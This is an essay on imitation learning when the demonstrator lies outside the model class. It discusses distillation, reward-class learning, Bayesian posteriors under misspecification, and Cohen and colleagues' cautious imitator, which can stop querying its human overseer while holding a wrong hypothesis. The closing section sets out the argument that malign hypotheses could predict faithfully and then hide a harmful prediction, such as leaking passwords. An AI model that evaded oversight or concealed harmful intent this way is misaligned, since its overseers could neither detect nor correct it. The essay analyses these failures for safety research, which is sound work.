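*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* already evaluates an imitator by the rewards it earns, using inverse reinforcement learning, and assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class. Other recent work drops the goal of matching the trajectory distribution. If the sales representative opens half of all emails with "Hello" and half with "Good morning", a program that always writes "Hello" is at least 0.5 away in total variation but may do the job equally well. If the program only has to earn about as much reward as the representative, the representative's policy need not belong to the policy class. The guarantees then depend on assumptions about rewards or their long-run values.

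### When a student model cannot represent its teacher

Zhang and colleagues studied this question in language models. Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning on the teacher's responses. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses, and training pushes it toward those to which the teacher assigns high probability.

They guaranteed realizability by training a model with reinforcement learning until it was good at a task, then using it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. Student and teacher have the same architecture, so some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. The tasks were Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and DeepScaleR. Fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. This agrees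 with Foster and colleagues' theorem.

Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the student's model family. For Countdown these were ground-truth solutions, and for GSM8K they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of the problems. During the GSM8K training, the student's score on a general knowledge test also fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 under the realizable teacher. However, the realizable teacher started from the same weights as the student, so its responses were probably closer to the student's own. The experiments do not show whether realizability or this similarity explains the better results. Zhang and colleagues did not test on-policy distillation with the outside demonstrations, and they rely on earlier studies to claim that it works better in such cases.

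### The coverage coefficient

Their first theorem shows that misspecification can make offline learning slow even with a horizon of 1, where errors cannot compound. Suppose clients make 20 kinds of request, all equally common, and for each kind one of two standard emails is right. The representative solves 99% of requests by telephone and sends the right email for the other 1%. A program that can only send emails could do the job perfectly, but few of the recorded requests include an email it can learn from. After 2,000 recorded requests, about 37% of the kinds still have no recorded email. The program has to guess for those, so it gets about 18% of requests wrong. If the representative had always used email, 20 recorded requests would have been enough to do equally well.

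The factor of 100 between these numbers is the coverage coefficient, C. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between the probability that the best policy in the class gives to an action and the probability that the demonstrator gives to it. Here the best policy always sends the right email, which the representative does with probability 0.01. If the demonstrator is optimal and belongs to the class, C is 1. For any value of C, Zhang and colleagues constructed problems of this kind where every offline method has an expected loss of at least order

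C × log(class size) / n,

up to a constant ceiling, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rho-estimator is no exception. Every email policy is at least 0.99 away from the representative in total variation, so a guarantee about distance is useless here, even though one of these policies is perfect.

If the program asked the representative what to do, as in DAgger, the answer would usually be "telephone". The program would learn much more by proposing an email and seeing how likely the representative is to send it, because the wrong email has probability zero. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of feedback for online learning, and their bound for that setting depends on how well the student's starting model covers the best policy, rather than how well the teacher covers it. If the starting model picks each email half the time, the coverage coefficient is 2 instead of 100. Like smoothed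 log loss, this feedback requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which a person generally cannot report.

### Misspecification that affects the reward

Access to the teacher's probabilities does not help if the student's limitations force it to trade reward for similarity. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, an action is a point (x, y), and the reward is 1 if y is at least 0. The teacher draws points from a Gaussian centered on (−2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and earns 0.977 on average. Two students use the same Gaussian but can choose only its center. Student A must keep the center on the line x = 0, and student B on the line y = x.

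On-policy distillation minimizes the KL divergence from student to teacher, which here is half the squared distance between their centers. Student A ends up at (0, 2) and earns 0.977, while student B ends up at (0, 0) and earns 0.5. B could also have earned 0.977 by moving to (2, 2), but that point is farther from the teacher. The total variation distance from the teacher is 0.68 for A and 0.84 for B. A guarantee based on that distance would allow A to lose up to 0.68, although A loses nothing.

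The second theorem gives a condition under which a high score from the teacher implies a high reward. We can write the teacher's score for a response, such as the logarithm of its probability, as

score = α × reward + h + b,

where α is positive, b depends only on the prompt, and h contains the teacher's other preferences, such as a taste for short answers. Such a split always exists, so the assumption is about h. Choose a good reference policy in the class. The misspecification–reward alignment condition requires that any policy in the class whose average score is no more than ε below the reference policy's has an average h at most δ above the reference policy's. Any policy within ε of the best score in the class then earns at most (ε + δ)/α less reward than the reference policy.

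This follows from subtracting the reference policy's average score from the other policy's. The b terms cancel, leaving α times the difference in reward plus the difference in h. The other policy's score is at most ε lower than the reference policy's, and its h is at most δ higher, so its reward is at most (ε + δ)/α lower. With α = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.04.

The condition holds if h is small compared with α, or if the student cannot act on the teacher's other preferences. For example, if every student that solves the problem needs a long chain of reasoning, a teacher's preference for short solutions barely distinguishes the good students from each other. Student A likewise cannot act on the teacher's preference for x near −2, while student B can, but only by lowering y.

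Checking the condition requires knowing the reward. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, as the reward and distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers separately into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also estimated (ε + δ)/α from 162 saved versions of the student. The estimate was much smaller for Skywork at every ε, as the theorem would suggest, though two teachers are a small sample.

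They also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a student of 8 billion parameters trained on its outputs, using 840 AIME responses from each.

| Feature of the responses | Difference between teacher and student |
|---|---|
| Length, in bins of 5,000 tokens (total variation) | 29.99% |
| Frequency of "wait" | 29.12% |
| Frequency of "thus" | 24.88% |
| Frequency of "maybe" | 23.29% |
| Frequency of "alternatively" | 6.20% |
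| Accuracy | 5.46% |

The difference in length alone makes the total variation distance at least about 30%. A guarantee based on that distance therefore cannot bound the accuracy gap below about 30 points, although the measured gap is 5.46 points.

### Assuming a class of rewards

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class but allows any demonstrator. A math problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording and layout. It may be easier to model what makes a solution correct than how a particular student writes.

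If the demonstrator always gives a best answer, this assumption is weaker than policy realizability. Each policy in a class defines a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so the resulting reward class is no larger than the policy class. The reverse fails because a single reward that accepts two answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who can mix the two in any proportion and vary the proportion by question.

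Behavior cloning can fail under the new assumption. Suppose the program has two candidate rewards. The strict reward accepts only refusing a discount, while the lenient reward accepts either refusing or granting it. The strict reward is the true one, and the representative always refuses. If the policy class contains every policy that is always correct under one of the two rewards, minimizing log loss determines only the replies to requests in the record. A policy that refuses those requests and grants all others fits the record perfectly, but it is nearly always wrong if nearly all future requests are new.

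Using a smaller class does not solve the problem. Suppose we keep one policy for each reward, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that the reward accepts. The true reward accepts 101 answers. A false one accepts 100, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator always gives that answer. The answer has probability 1/100 under the false reward's policy and 1/101 under the true reward's policy, so behavior cloning selects the false reward's policy however much data it has, and is wrong 99% of the time.

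For a demonstrator who is always right, Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Give every reward in the class a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer accepted by rewards with the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and remove every reward that rejects it. Double the weight of each reward that accepts it but rejects the algorithm's own answer.

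The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its own answer was right. But that answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrator's, so the doubling adds no more weight than the removals take away, and the total never grows. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total. With a million rewards, the algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces. A majority vote among the remaining rewards, without the doubling, can make almost half a million mistakes.

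For new questions, the program answers as the algorithm would have at a randomly chosen point in its run. With a million rewards, about 41,000 demonstrations are enough to reduce the error rate to 1% with 99% confidence. But the algorithm can't be run on all the rewards that a neural network can represent, because it would have to store a weight for each one.

Demonstrators who make mistakes are harder to learn from. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the inverse square of the permitted loss when the demonstrator is imperfect. If one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time, identifying the right answer with 99% confidence takes about 3,400 demonstrations. The problem disappears if the imitator can submit both answers and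 have a checker pick the better one, but a program that sends emails to clients gets only one attempt.

The reward class can also be misspecified. Suppose a discount request has three possible replies. Two thirds of the time, the first two are both acceptable and the representative picks one at random. The rest of the time, only the third is acceptable. The program can't distinguish these cases, though the representative can. Each reply makes up a third of the record, which would look the same if the first or second reply were the one acceptable only a third of the time. A program could be right two thirds of the time by avoiding that reply, but no method can guarantee more than five ninths from the record alone, however long it is. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that learning from demonstrations can fail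 when no hypothesis about correctness is right.

They also show that an infinite reward class can be impossible to learn even when it contains the truth. In their example, one reward accepts answers 2 and 3 to every question. All the others accept answer 1 to every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. A complete list of the correct answers to one question would show whether answer 1 is right, but demonstrations from someone who never gives answer 1 will never show this.

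### Values when actions have consequences

A reward class can be enough when each answer is judged on its own. In a correspondence, however, each reply affects what the client does next, and knowing that a signed contract is good is not enough to determine which reply leads to one. Viano and colleagues proved that two steps are enough to cause this problem. In their construction, the learner is given the exact reward and can query the demonstrator, yet the number of episodes it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states.

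The demonstrator's value function contains the missing information, because the value of an action includes the rewards that come later. The imitator's expected loss is the average difference in value between the demonstrator's action and its own in the states it reaches, summed over all steps. The true value function is unknown, so their algorithm OVI trains each step against the function in the class that makes this difference largest. If the difference is small for that function, it is also small for the true value function, as long as the true function is in the class.

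For general environments with more than one step, the table shows when the amount of data needed can grow with the logarithm of the class size rather than with the number of states.

| What the class is known to contain | Recordings only | With queries to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | No | No |
| The demonstrator's value function | No | Yes |
| The demonstrator's policy | Yes | Yes |

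Recordings alone are not enough when the learner works with value functions, because two actions can be equally valuable to a demonstrator who uses only one of them. A policy computed from the values will use both, and the one the demonstrator never uses may lead to situations that the recordings do not cover. Viano and colleagues give a two-step example where such policies have an expected loss of at least 1/4 even with unlimited recordings. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) needs no queries because it makes assumptions about the value functions of the policies that its learning algorithm produces. These assumptions also restrict the environment, so a larger class of value functions does not necessarily satisfy them.

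Text generation is an exception to the table's first row, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Joshi and colleagues can therefore treat a whole response as one action and assume only a reward class. But their algorithm has to search all possible responses for the best one, whereas OVI chooses one token at a time. Halving the loss permitted by OVI's guarantee multiplies the number of queries by 16, although a variant reduces this factor to 4. Viano and colleagues leave open what happens when the value function is misspecified.

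### Which events a reward guarantee covers

In a synthetic test by Viano and colleagues, OVI's reward quickly approached the demonstrator's, but the total variation distance between OVI's trajectory distribution and the demonstrator's did not shrink. DAgger reduced this distance, but its reward improved more slowly.

This difference could matter a lot for safety. Suppose the company measures client satisfaction at the end of each correspondence, when false promises have pleased clients but not yet disappointed them. A program could match the representative's average score, and so satisfy a guarantee about average satisfaction, while promising nonexistent features to a fifth of clients, which the representative never does. A total variation distance of at most 0.05 would limit such promises to 5% of correspondences, even if nobody had thought of them in advance. Different distributions of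 reward can also have the same average. Mean satisfaction is 0.8 if every client scores 0.8, but also if four fifths score 1 and the rest score 0.

The company can cover more events by adding rewards to the class. The guarantee by Joshi and colleagues applies to all rewards in the class at once, because the algorithm is not told which one is true. The company could list a million things the representative never does, and for each one define a reward of 0 if a reply does it and 1 otherwise. As long as some reply avoids them all, the same 41,000 demonstrations would limit each to 1% of replies. One entry on the list could be "any of the others", which would limit their combined rate to 1% too. Chakraborty and Ma use the term robust evaluation for the stronger requirement of doing well on every reward at once. For imitators that give a single answer, they found that it takes at most a constant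 factor more demonstrations than competing on one unknown reward.

Someone still has to write the list, and the program must be able to recognize each event from the request and the reply. The list also can't cover every possible event. A question with K possible answers has 2 to the power of K sets of answers, each of which is a possible event, so the logarithm in the bound would be proportional to K, which is astronomically large for a 200-token email. Doing well on every possible reward is the same as being close in total variation, so a complete list would bring back the original problem. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference between earning a single reward and matching a distribution with a reward that accepts every answer. A learner can earn it without any data, even though no amount of data is enough to match a demonstrator's distribution over infinitely many questions.

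They consider matching needlessly demanding. Any correct solution would win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, whatever its wording, spacing or punctuation. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about style and wording, and the AIME results support them. The argument is strong for mathematics and programming, where a checker can recognize a correct answer. It is weaker for the sales representative, because nobody can write down everything that a good representative avoids, which is a large part of the reason for imitating a person.

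The general case for the safety of imitation also does not automatically apply to a learner that searches for high rewards, which needs a separate defense. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. The algorithm by Joshi and colleagues instead searches all possible answers and picks the one with the most weight behind it, whether or not any person would give it. If false promises don't affect any reward in the class, nothing in the search prevents the algorithm from picking an answer that contains them.

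In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls maximization a sensible response when exact imitation is impossible, and the only well-understood one. He would still like to repair direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems. A program that cannot telephone may serve clients best by writing a longer email than the representative it imitates would write, but a goal of matching the representative's emails would discourage it from doing so.

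A possible compromise is to group answers that differ only in style, then match the demonstrator's distribution over the groups. The distance between the grouped distributions can be small even when the distance before grouping is close to 1. But someone has to decide which differences are only style, and if they group a false promise with an honest answer, the guarantee no longer limits how often the program makes that false promise.

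## Bayesian imitators whose prior leaves out the human

A Bayesian mixture loses its fixed limit on total KL error if the prior leaves out the demonstrator's policy. A weaker bound still holds, but it allows the error to grow for as long as the imitator runs, and the posterior can become almost certain of a wrong hypothesis. Such false certainty is a particular problem for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, because it queries the human only when hypotheses with substantial posterior weight disagree.

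### What remains of the mixture bound

The proof of the original bound also works if we replace the true policy with any substitute in the class. If the substitute's prior weight is v, the mixture gives every sequence at least v times the substitute's probability, so

log(truth / mixture) ≤ log(1/v) + log(truth / substitute),

where each word stands for the probability that the policy gives to the sequence. Averaging over the sequences that the demonstrator produces gives

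total KL error of the mixture ≤ log(1/v) + total KL error of the substitute.

The bound holds for every hypothesis in the class, so we can use whichever gives the lowest total. Suppose the best substitute has a prior weight of one in a million and a KL error of 0.001 per reply. The first term is 13.8, and the second exceeds it after about 13,800 replies. From then on the bound grows almost in proportion to the number of replies. If the substitute assigns zero probability to something the demonstrator does, the second term is infinite.

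A constructed example shows that the imitator's actual error can grow along with the bound. A sales representative answers each price inquiry with either a written quote or an invitation to a meeting, chosen at random with equal probability. The imitator considers only two hypotheses, with equal prior weight. One gives the quote a probability of 1/4 and the other 3/4. Each has a KL error of 0.144 per reply, so over 1,000 replies the bound is 144.5. The mixture's actual expected error is about 131. If one of the hypotheses had been true, the total expected error would have stayed below 0.7 for any number of replies.

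### Which hypotheses the posterior favors

Each observed reply multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. If the replies are independent, the log odds move, on average, toward the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the demonstrator. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set that may contain several hypotheses. He also gave an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed distribution over that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much richer models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. According to a review by Jewson (2026), *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*,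 more data reduces the influence of the prior but does not generally reduce the effect of a wrong model.

The nearest hypothesis in KL divergence also has the lowest expected log loss, so in the example with Dutch clients a Bayesian imitator would end up with the same inferior policy as behavior cloning.

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior still tends to concentrate on one of them, and which one depends on chance. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this because Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often report near certainty, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. In their simplest case, a coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which typically gets larger as the number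 of tosses grows. One hypothesis has more than 99% of the posterior probability in 73% of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in 99% of data sets after a million.

A near tie can be worse, because the posterior may put almost all its weight on the inferior hypothesis. If the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually settles on it. But after 1,000 tosses, the second has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. Yang and Zhu found that this share stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The effect requires hypotheses that err in opposite directions. With 0.4 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, the posterior settles on 0.42 without strongly favoring 0.4 along the way.

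### When a good hypothesis loses

With infinitely many hypotheses, the best one can permanently lose nearly all its posterior weight. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for a learner that predicts one of two labels, which here could be the representative's two possible replies. One good hypothesis is wrong about 20% of requests, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong about 30%. The result holds for any prior weight below 1 on the good hypothesis. Under each hypothesis, errors are equally likely whatever the request looks like, but in reality they are not.

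In their construction, 40% of requests are easy and every bad hypothesis gets them right. On the other 60%, each bad hypothesis predicts at random. After 100 requests, about one bad hypothesis in 2⁶⁰ has predicted all 60 hard ones correctly. If the prior declines slowly along the list of hypotheses, the first of these has a prior weight of about 2⁻⁶⁰, and it gives the record a probability close to 1. The good hypothesis, with its 20% errors, gives the record a probability of only about 2⁻⁷². The bad hypothesis therefore has roughly 4,000 times as much posterior weight, unless the prior strongly favored the good one, and more data increases the ratio. It soon starts making errors, but by then other bad hypotheses have matched an even longer record by chance, so the imitator's error rate stays at about 30%.

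When the best error rate is 20%, the posterior's error rate can be as high as 36%, and when the best is 1%, it can be almost 4%. Grünwald and Langford also proved an upper limit on the error rate, using the mixture bound, which still holds under misspecification. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss, and the bound limits the total. With a best error rate of 1%, the long-run average error rate cannot exceed about 8%.

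Other methods avoid this problem, such as choosing the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of observed errors and a penalty for low prior weight. The learner's error rate then converges to that of the best hypothesis in the class. Bayesian learners also avoid it if the class is finite or otherwise simple enough, because there are too few hypotheses for one always to fit the data well by chance. The posterior also converges if the class contains all mixtures of its members, but the nearest mixture in KL divergence may have a higher error rate than the best original hypothesis.

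Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behavior in an ordinary curve-fitting problem. Half of their data points scattered around a flat line, and the other half lay exactly at one point on it. The flat line was among the candidates and had substantial prior weight. But the models assumed equal noise everywhere, and as data accumulated the posterior shifted to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. When the noise was equal everywhere, Bayesian inference worked very well. This evidence comes from simulations rather than a proof, and it does not show how often real data cause the same problem.

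The mixture of these complicated curves had a lower log loss than any single candidate, including the flat line, even though its squared error was much worse. An engineer who monitors only log loss would therefore see nothing wrong.

### Giving the data less weight

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is a tempered posterior,

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η,

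with a learning rate η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the imitator never learns. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. It goes through the record in order, and for each candidate η it adds up the log loss to expect when a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the tempered posterior, predicts the next outcome. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Scoring the mixture instead would favor values near 1, because the mixture's log loss looks good even when the posterior has gone wrong. In one of the curve-fitting problems SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and performed very well. Across the experiments it clearly beat standard Bayes when the model was wrong and did hardly worse when the model was right.

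However, tempering cannot add a missing hypothesis. With η fixed at 0.4, each toss of the fair coin moves the log odds only 0.4 times as far. The posterior still becomes as extreme as it would without tempering, but it takes about six times as many tosses.

Other methods replace log loss in the posterior with a different loss, which changes the hypothesis that counts as nearest. Jewson mentions versions based on Hellinger and total variation distance, which are less sensitive to rare outcomes. The early ones needed a separate estimate of the data's distribution, which limited them to problems with few dimensions. He also notes that under misspecification the spread of the posterior no longer measures uncertainty correctly. An imitator that asks for help only when its posterior is uncertain may therefore ask too rarely.

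### The cautious imitator

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed does the following at each step:

1. Compute the posterior weights from the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action.
2. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. These hypotheses form the top set.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives to it, and take the action with that probability.
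4. With the probability left over, query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

For example, suppose the top set contains two hypotheses about discount requests. Under one, the representative refers the client to a manager with probability 0.1, and under the other, with probability 0.2. The imitator refers the client with probability 0.1, refuses the discount with probability 0.8, and queries with probability 0.1. It takes an action on its own only if every hypothesis in the top set gives that action positive probability. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses in the set, so the imitator queries more often and takes fewer risks.

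Cohen and colleagues simulated this with their travel agent, whose policy is one of the 531,441 hypotheses, and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit as soon as some other set of probabilities explained the recommendations 100 times better than the client's own preferences did. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator made an average of 487 queries per run, and no client quit.

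### Where the five theorems use realizability

All five theorems assume realizability, which Cohen and colleagues call Assumption 1. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, A the number of possible actions, and s = A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

| Theorem | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | The cubed query probabilities, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most s |
| 2 | With probability at least 1 − α/w, the demonstrator's policy never leaves the top set |
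| 3 | If it never leaves, the cubed gaps between the imitator's unaided action probabilities and the demonstrator's have an expected total of at most s/(1 − α/w) |
| 4 | If it never leaves, the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w) |
| 5 | The probability that the imitator causes an event while the demonstrator's policy is still in the top set goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does |

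Theorem 1 uses the prior weight w directly. Its proof must show that the top hypotheses cannot keep disagreeing at the steps where the demonstrator acts. This requires the sum of the top hypotheses' probabilities for the record, weighted by the prior, to be at least w times the demonstrator's probability for it. The demonstrator's own term in the sum guarantees this if the demonstrator's policy is in the class. Otherwise, w is zero and s is infinite.

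The cube appears because the proof bounds the squared disagreement at queried steps, and the probability of querying at a step equals the disagreement. The sum of cubes can be finite even if the imitator never stops querying. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The bound is also extremely loose. For the travel agent, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum it limits cannot exceed the expected number of queries, which was about 487.

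The proof of Theorem 2 tracks the inverse of the posterior weight of the demonstrator's policy. When that policy generates the actions, the expected inverse weight never rises. Since the inverse weight also starts at 1/w and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w, which is about 5 in a billion for the travel agent. The argument fails for any hypothesis other than the demonstrator's policy. In the example with quotes and meetings, the expected odds against each of the two hypotheses rise by a factor of 5/3 at every query.

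Theorems 3 to 5 need the demonstrator's policy to be in the top set at every step, which ensures that the minimum in step 3 never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action. The imitator's unaided probabilities sum to q less than the demonstrator's, where q is the query probability, so Theorem 3 follows from Theorem 1. Including actions the demonstrator chooses when queried, the imitator's overall probability for any action is at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's. Adding up the excesses over t steps gives Theorem 4, and multiplying the factors gives Theorem 5. Both theorems also assume that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action.

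Theorem 5 is strongest for events that are impossible under the demonstrator, since the imitator cannot cause them either as long as the demonstrator's policy is in the top set. It is very weak for events that are possible but unlikely, because the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about exp(−s^(1/3) t^(2/3)). With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that threshold is about 10^(−214,000).

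### Two wrong hypotheses

The example with quotes and meetings shows how the cautious imitator behaves when realizability fails. The representative chooses each reply with probability 1/2, but the imitator's only two hypotheses give a quote probability 1/4 and 3/4. At first both hypotheses are in the top set, and the lowest probability they give either reply is 1/4. The imitator therefore sends a quote with probability 1/4, proposes a meeting with probability 1/4 and queries the representative with probability 1/2. The representative splits the queries evenly, so the overall behavior matches the representative's exactly.

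Each answer multiplies or divides the odds between the hypotheses by 3, so the posterior depends only on one reply's lead, which is how many more times the representative has chosen it than the other. The less likely hypothesis leaves the top set once its weight drops below α = 0.001. This requires a lead of 7, since a lead of 6 gives odds of only 3⁶ = 729 to 1, while a lead of 7 gives 3⁷ = 2,187 to 1. The lead changes by one at random with each query, and this random walk takes an average of 7² = 49 queries to get 7 away from zero. At one query every two steps, that is about 98 steps.

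Only one hypothesis is then left, so there is no disagreement between hypotheses and the query probability drops to zero. Without new answers, the weights never change and the excluded hypothesis cannot return. From then on, the imitator sends quotes with probability 1/4 or 3/4, and its distribution at every step is 0.25 away from the representative's in total variation. Over the next 100 replies, the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions grows to more than 0.96.

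With a smaller α, the imitator takes longer to stop asking, but for any positive α it eventually stops with probability 1. At α = 10⁻¹⁴, the required lead is 30, which takes 900 queries on average to reach.

This looks like success to anyone watching the queries. The sum of the cubed query probabilities averages about 12, so queries die out as Theorem 1 concludes, even though the theorem's assumption fails. A low query rate is evidence of accurate imitation only if the demonstrator's policy is still in the top set.

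Forcing the imitator to ask occasionally would not repair its behavior. The lead would keep wandering, and after 10,000 queries the chance that both hypotheses were in the top set would be only about 6%. But engineers could use the answers to detect that the model is wrong. If the surviving hypothesis predicts 75 quotes in 100 answers and the representative gives about 50, the gap is nearly six standard deviations.

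Closer hypotheses make the damage smaller and slower. If they gave the quote probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, an α of 0.001 would allow about 30,000 queries spread over 1.5 million steps, and the final gap would be 0.01 per step.

### Does a good approximation keep the imitator safe?

Cohen and colleagues left approximate realizability to later work, but they consider it plausible that if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too.

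Part of this is easy to show. Suppose the best approximation is in the top set at some step. The imitator takes each action on its own with at most the probability that the approximation gives to it, and otherwise the human chooses. The chance of a harmful action at that step is therefore at most

approximation's probability of harm + q × human's probability of harm,

where q is again the query probability. If the human never makes a false promise and the approximation never gives one a probability above 0.00001, the chance of any false promise in 1,000 replies is at most 1%, provided the approximation stays in the top set throughout.

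For harm that takes several steps, the approximation and the human must also be safe in combination. Suppose a human sales representative quotes prices before tax and adds the tax to the invoice later, while the approximation quotes prices with tax included and adds nothing to the invoice. Either practice is harmless on its own. But if the human writes the quote and the imitator writes the invoice as the approximation would, the company undercharges the client.

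Keeping the approximation in the top set is harder, and the conjecture can fail without it. Suppose the representative again sends quotes with probability 1/2. Hypothesis X puts this probability at 0.42 and hypothesis Y puts it at 0.6, and the two have equal prior weight. If a client asks whether the product has a certain feature that it lacks, the representative and X always say no, but Y always says yes. No client asks this until the imitator has stopped making queries.

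X is the better approximation, and neither X nor the representative ever makes the false promise. But the representative's choices between quotes and meetings may still happen to favor Y, as in Yang and Zhu's near tie. With α at 0.001, X drops out of the top set first in about 31% of runs. That leaves only Y, and the imitator then makes the false promise every time a client asks. An ordinary Bayesian learner that kept observing the representative would eventually return to X, but the cautious imitator has stopped observing. Reducing α to 10⁻¹⁴ lowers that share to about 2.5%. If X had given quotes a probability of 0.4 instead, the two hypotheses would fit ordinary inquiries equally well, and the share would be one half for every α.

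A single earlier question about the feature would have prevented this. X and Y would have disagreed completely, so the imitator would have queried the representative, whose "no" would have ruled out Y. Y's flaw stays hidden by accident here, but a malign hypothesis would hide its flaw on purpose.

A modified version of Theorem 2 does hold for a limited number of queries. Let R be the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for an action and the approximation's, over all situations. Each query raises the approximation's expected inverse weight by at most a factor of R. If v is its prior weight, the chance that it leaves the top set within n queries is at most

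α × Rⁿ / v.

If the approximation never understates an action's probability by more than a factor of 1.01, then Rⁿ is about 21,000 after 1,000 queries. Making α 21,000 times smaller then gives the same assurance as realizability would with the original α. For the hypothesis that gives quotes a probability of 1/4, R is 2, and Rⁿ is about 10³⁰¹ after 1,000 queries. If the approximation gives zero probability to something the human does, R is infinite. Someone also has to impose the limit on queries, because Theorem 1 no longer provides one.

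The best approximation may also depend on which steps the imitator asks about, because it learns only from queries, which it makes where the top hypotheses disagree. Grünwald and Langford's construction shows that querying selectively can help. On the hard requests alone, a lucky hypothesis loses about one bit per request through its lower prior weight, while the good hypothesis loses only 0.72 bits per request in log loss, so the good one would keep the most weight. But when a learner influences its own data, its actions may not converge. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note that this sometimes happens to agents that act, observe the consequence and update a possibly wrong model.

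## Whether malign hypotheses could capture an imitator

Hypothesis Y, with its false promise about a product feature, was merely wrong and survived by luck. A malign hypothesis predicts the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction would serve a goal of its own. It might correctly predict ten thousand of the representative's emails and then predict that the representative would send a stranger the password to the company's servers. A long run of correct predictions is evidence that a merely wrong hypothesis seldom errs, but it is no evidence about what a malign one will predict next, because the record would be the same whether or not the next prediction was malign.

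A class as broad as all computer programs contains such hypotheses, even though nobody would deliberately put one into a prior. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that they might control the predictions that matter most. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the argument in more detail. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument possibly rather than probably correct for the systems people will actually build.

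### The argument

The argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which weights all programs by length and ignores how long they take to run. It has four premises.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole worlds in which reasoning agents evolve.
2. Some of these agents would want to influence whoever predicts with this prior, and would work out which predictions are worth influencing.
3. They would make their world's output match the predictor's data until a wrong prediction gained them something.
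4. Together, such programs outweigh the program that describes the demonstrator honestly.

If all four hold, the imitator's action at a critical moment depends on what the simulated agents want. No one has proved any of the premises, and the probabilities people assign to them are guesses.

Mark Xu uses an analogy to explain how the shortest description of a person's emails could involve describing another world. He imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to execute it. Any safety feature of the new language would be useless, because nearly every short program would bypass it.

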